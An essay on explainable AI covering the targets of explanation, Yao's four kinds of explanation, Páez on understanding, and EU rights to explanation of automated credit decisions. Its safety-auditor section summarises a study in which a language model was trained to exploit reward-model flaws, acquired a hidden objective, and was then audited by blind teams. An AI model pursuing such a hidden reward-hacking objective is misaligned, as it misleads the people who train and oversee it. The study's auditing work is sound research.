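One view is that only the model should be explained. Rudin builds this into the definition of "explanation". A practical argument for it is that researchers can test a claim about a model by changing the model or its inputs as often as they like, whereas a claim about lungs or loans needs evidence from outside the model. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by 49 researchers, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) would keep the technical study of models as long as nobody presents its results as explanations of the world.

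Others hold that explanations should ultimately be about the world, at least in science. Beisbart's account of understanding supports this, since a scientist who wants to know why something happens needs a law, a cause or a mechanism, and a description of a network is at best a step towards one. But this argument doesn't extend to people who aren't doing science. For example, a customer disputing a bank's decision doesn't need a theory of why people default on loans.

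The third view is that the right target depends on who is asking and why. The philosopher Carlos Zednik argued in 2021 that people with different roles ask different questions about a system, and that an explanation succeeds if it helps them to perform their roles. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four kinds of explanation, none of which can replace the others. For a bank's credit model, they might be:

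- Diagnostic: which inputs lowered this applicant's score.
- Expectation: what the model does in general, for example that a higher income never lowers the score.
- Explication: an account of the score that this particular applicant can understand.
- Role: why it is acceptable to use the model for this purpose, including who reviews its decisions.

Yao separates them because each identifies something different that people could change. Yao adopts a theory of causation on which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability. Developers may have to change the trained model to correct a particular output, or use a different design to get a general guarantee. The bank has to present an explanation better if an applicant can't follow it. It may have to put a person in charge if the model is unsuitable for its role.

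Yao would call methods such as LIME and saliency maps "diagnostics" instead of explanations, and compares them to a flight recorder. The recorder's data may show which readings were abnormal before a crash, but investigators also look at the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations, and recommend how to prevent another crash.

The four kinds are not fully independent. An explanation can satisfy an applicant and still be false, so Yao wants any easily understood explanation to be based on accurate diagnostics.

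All four concern the model and its use, so they leave out a scientist who wants to explain a disease. But Yao's reason for separating them applies to this case too. Someone who hopes to prevent the disease has to know what would change it, and changing the model would not affect the disease.

### Should the aim be understanding instead?

Páez argues that XAI should aim at understanding instead of explanation. In the philosophy of science, an explanation traditionally has to be true, and Páez thinks this is impossible for a black box's decisions, because nobody can trace them through the network's millions of connected values. Páez points out that a doctor or parole officer who uses a model won't become a computer scientist, so the test should be what they can understand. A good explanation doesn't guarantee trust either, because trusting a model means deciding to act on its output, and that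 also depends on a person's goals and aversion to risk.

An explanation can be partly false and still help people understand. A subway map distorts distances, but passengers can rely on it because it shows the right lines, stations and connections. Páez wants simple substitute models to describe black boxes in the same way. They should be as faithful as possible and suit their intended users, with their failures stated openly.

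But Páez doesn't think just any feeling of understanding is enough. Changing a few inputs and watching the output gives only a "functional" understanding, which may not hold when conditions change and doesn't settle who is responsible for a harmful decision. To understand one decision properly, a person needs some grasp of how the model works.

Páez is probably right that nobody can give a complete and true explanation of a large network's decision, but partial explanations can be true. For example, a source tag made Lapuschkin and colleagues' classifier mistake a car for a horse. The subway analogy also has a weakness, because mapmakers know the real subway and can tell which distortions are harmless, while someone who fits a simple model to a black box often can't.

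Explaining for the sake of understanding still requires choosing a target, because a person can understand a model without understanding the disease it predicts, and vice versa.

### A person refused credit

In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) contrast the question "why did the system deny me credit" with "why am I not credit-worthy", either of which a rejected applicant might ask. They say that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble with this distinction. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs an answer to the first question, because the system may have used incorrect data or an unlawful criterion.

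The target here is the whole system that made the decision, which can combine several models with business rules and blacklists, as Martens and colleagues note. If a bank's system automatically rejects an applicant for being on a blacklist, even a perfect explanation of the applicant's score would not give the reason for the refusal.

A case from Austria shows how an explanation can fail to account for a decision. A mobile phone operator refused to give a woman, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score that showed very good credit, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrets as a reason not to tell her more.

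In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The agency had to explain the calculation that led to the refusal, even if it had described a different one to CK.

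The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a list of every step isn't enough. The judges suggested it might be sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to what Páez calls functional understanding, and it suits the right's purpose of letting people contest a decision.

It has limits, though. A change that improves an applicant's score may not make them more likely to repay, as in Chen, Janizek and colleagues' loan experiment. Companies can also choose which changes to mention. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, held her job for ten years longer and borrowed $100,000 less. All of this is true of the system, but the bank deliberately leaves out the most important fact, which is that it would also have approved the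 loan if she were a man.

Checking for such omissions takes more information than most applicants could use. The Vienna court's expert wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to CK, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A judge who has the formula could also check whether the simple explanation is accurate. One decision may need two explanations, a short one for the applicant and a detailed one for whoever verifies it.

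Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, gives people a further right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that they believe have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the AI system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right includes decisions that people make on the basis of a system's output, so the explanation may also have to cover what a loan officer did with the score.

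In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that these explanations must enable people to recognise a breach of the law and complain about it. It also points out that Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so the GDPR would take precedence in a case like CK's.

It is uncertain when people will be able to use Article 86. Its starting date is 2 August 2026, according to *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and a July 2026 law amending the Act postponed other provisions but not this one. But the article applies only to certain listed high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules that classify these systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then,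 a bank could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover its system because the system is not yet legally high-risk.

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) generally exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

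### A safety auditor

A safety auditor wants to know what a model is disposed to do, including in situations nobody has tried. Explaining one output isn't enough, and a list of past outputs may miss important behavior.

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a test of whether auditors could discover such a disposition. They taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model came to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things this training had never rewarded.

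Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. Three found the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose unusual behaviour. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it. That team lacked access to both the model's internals and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which kind of access mattered more.

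Auditors can use training data to decide what to look for and to explain how a model acquired an objective. But the data can't show that the model did acquire it, since a model can learn about flaws in reward models without exploiting them. Auditors have to check that by testing the model's behaviour or changing its activations. Records of what the training rewarded would also have been an incomplete guide, because the model later did things that were not in them.

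### A scientist, and the charge against XAI

A scientist wants to know about the phenomenon. Afroogh and colleagues charge that XAI "explains the model, not the world", while its users take the results as explanations of the world. They blame this partly on words such as "reasons" and "decision factors", which invite people to think of real causes. They set out the possibilities in a table, paraphrased here:

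| | Explanations of the model | Explanations of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | Correctly identifies causes inside the model | Correctly identifies causes inside the model, but wrongly implies that they are also causes in the world |
| Correlations | Wrongly presents a correlation inside the model as a cause | Presents a correlation from the model as an explanation of a real phenomenon |

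Traces of the hospital in an image raise the X-ray network's pneumonia score, but this does not show that going to that hospital causes pneumonia.

Only the top left cell describes a success. The table leaves out correct explanations of the world that began with a model, such as the theorem about knots, and correlations that researchers report as correlations. It is therefore more useful as a list of mistakes than as a guide to everything XAI can do. Elsewhere, Afroogh and colleagues allow that attributions can suggest hypotheses, which need causal evidence before anyone treats them as explanations. Boge and Mosig largely agree.

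Afroogh and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations don't always help the people who use them. In a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, a biased model's advice and explanations together lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. This drop combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations did harm, but they did not help the clinicians notice the bias. In another study, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones.

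The best reply to the charge that XAI fails to explain the world is that it was only ever meant to explain models. Afroogh and colleagues ask why, in that case, the field tries to win doctors' trust and sells its products for decisions about real patients.

Their answer is a fair criticism of how companies market XAI, but it doesn't show that doctors need every explanation to be about the world. A doctor deciding whether to rely on the X-ray network has good reason to ask whether it uses traces of the hospital. That question is about the model, and the answer could prevent a wrong diagnosis.

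They also argue that because any science must be grounded in facts and real-world phenomena, XAI's explanations can't be "world-independent". But an explanation can be scientific and still be only about the network, because a trained network is itself a real thing, and what happens when someone changes its input is an empirical fact.

They also settle part of the dispute in advance by defining XAI as explaining a black box with a second, approximate model or with scores for the importance of its inputs. They argue, much as Rudin does, that nobody can count on the second model to be faithful. This is a reasonable warning about substitute models, but it doesn't apply to experiments on the original model, which provide some of the best evidence in the field.

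Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify and certify a model's outputs than explain them to users. They compare this to how doctors have safely used the painkiller acetaminophen for decades without fully understanding how it works. Verification is necessary, but it can miss a shortcut that also works in the test data, such as using chest drains to recognise collapsed lungs. Testers who knew that a network relied on drains could make sure to include patients with collapsed lungs who don't have a drain yet.

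### What goes wrong when the target is mistaken

An example from Afroogh and colleagues shows how easy it is to confuse the targets. In a neuroradiology study, the language model BERT read text and assigned protocols for scans. Researchers used integrated gradients to highlight the words that mattered to its choices. Removing those words made the model perform much worse, which suggests that it relied on them. But experts found that the highlighted words were often generic or irrelevant, and that the highlighting missed medically decisive concepts.

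Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. The experts' review doesn't establish this, because it compared the heatmaps with medical knowledge, not with the model. The heatmaps may have correctly shown that the model relied on the wrong words. The removal test did test the model, and its result is evidence against the conclusion. It isn't conclusive, though, because a model can behave oddly on text with missing words.

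Developers who blamed the heatmaps might look for a method that highlights more medical terms, and keep a model that chooses scans for bad reasons. If they instead accepted that the heatmaps were right about the model, they would try to repair it. A radiologist could wrongly assume that the highlighted words were medically important because the model relied on them.
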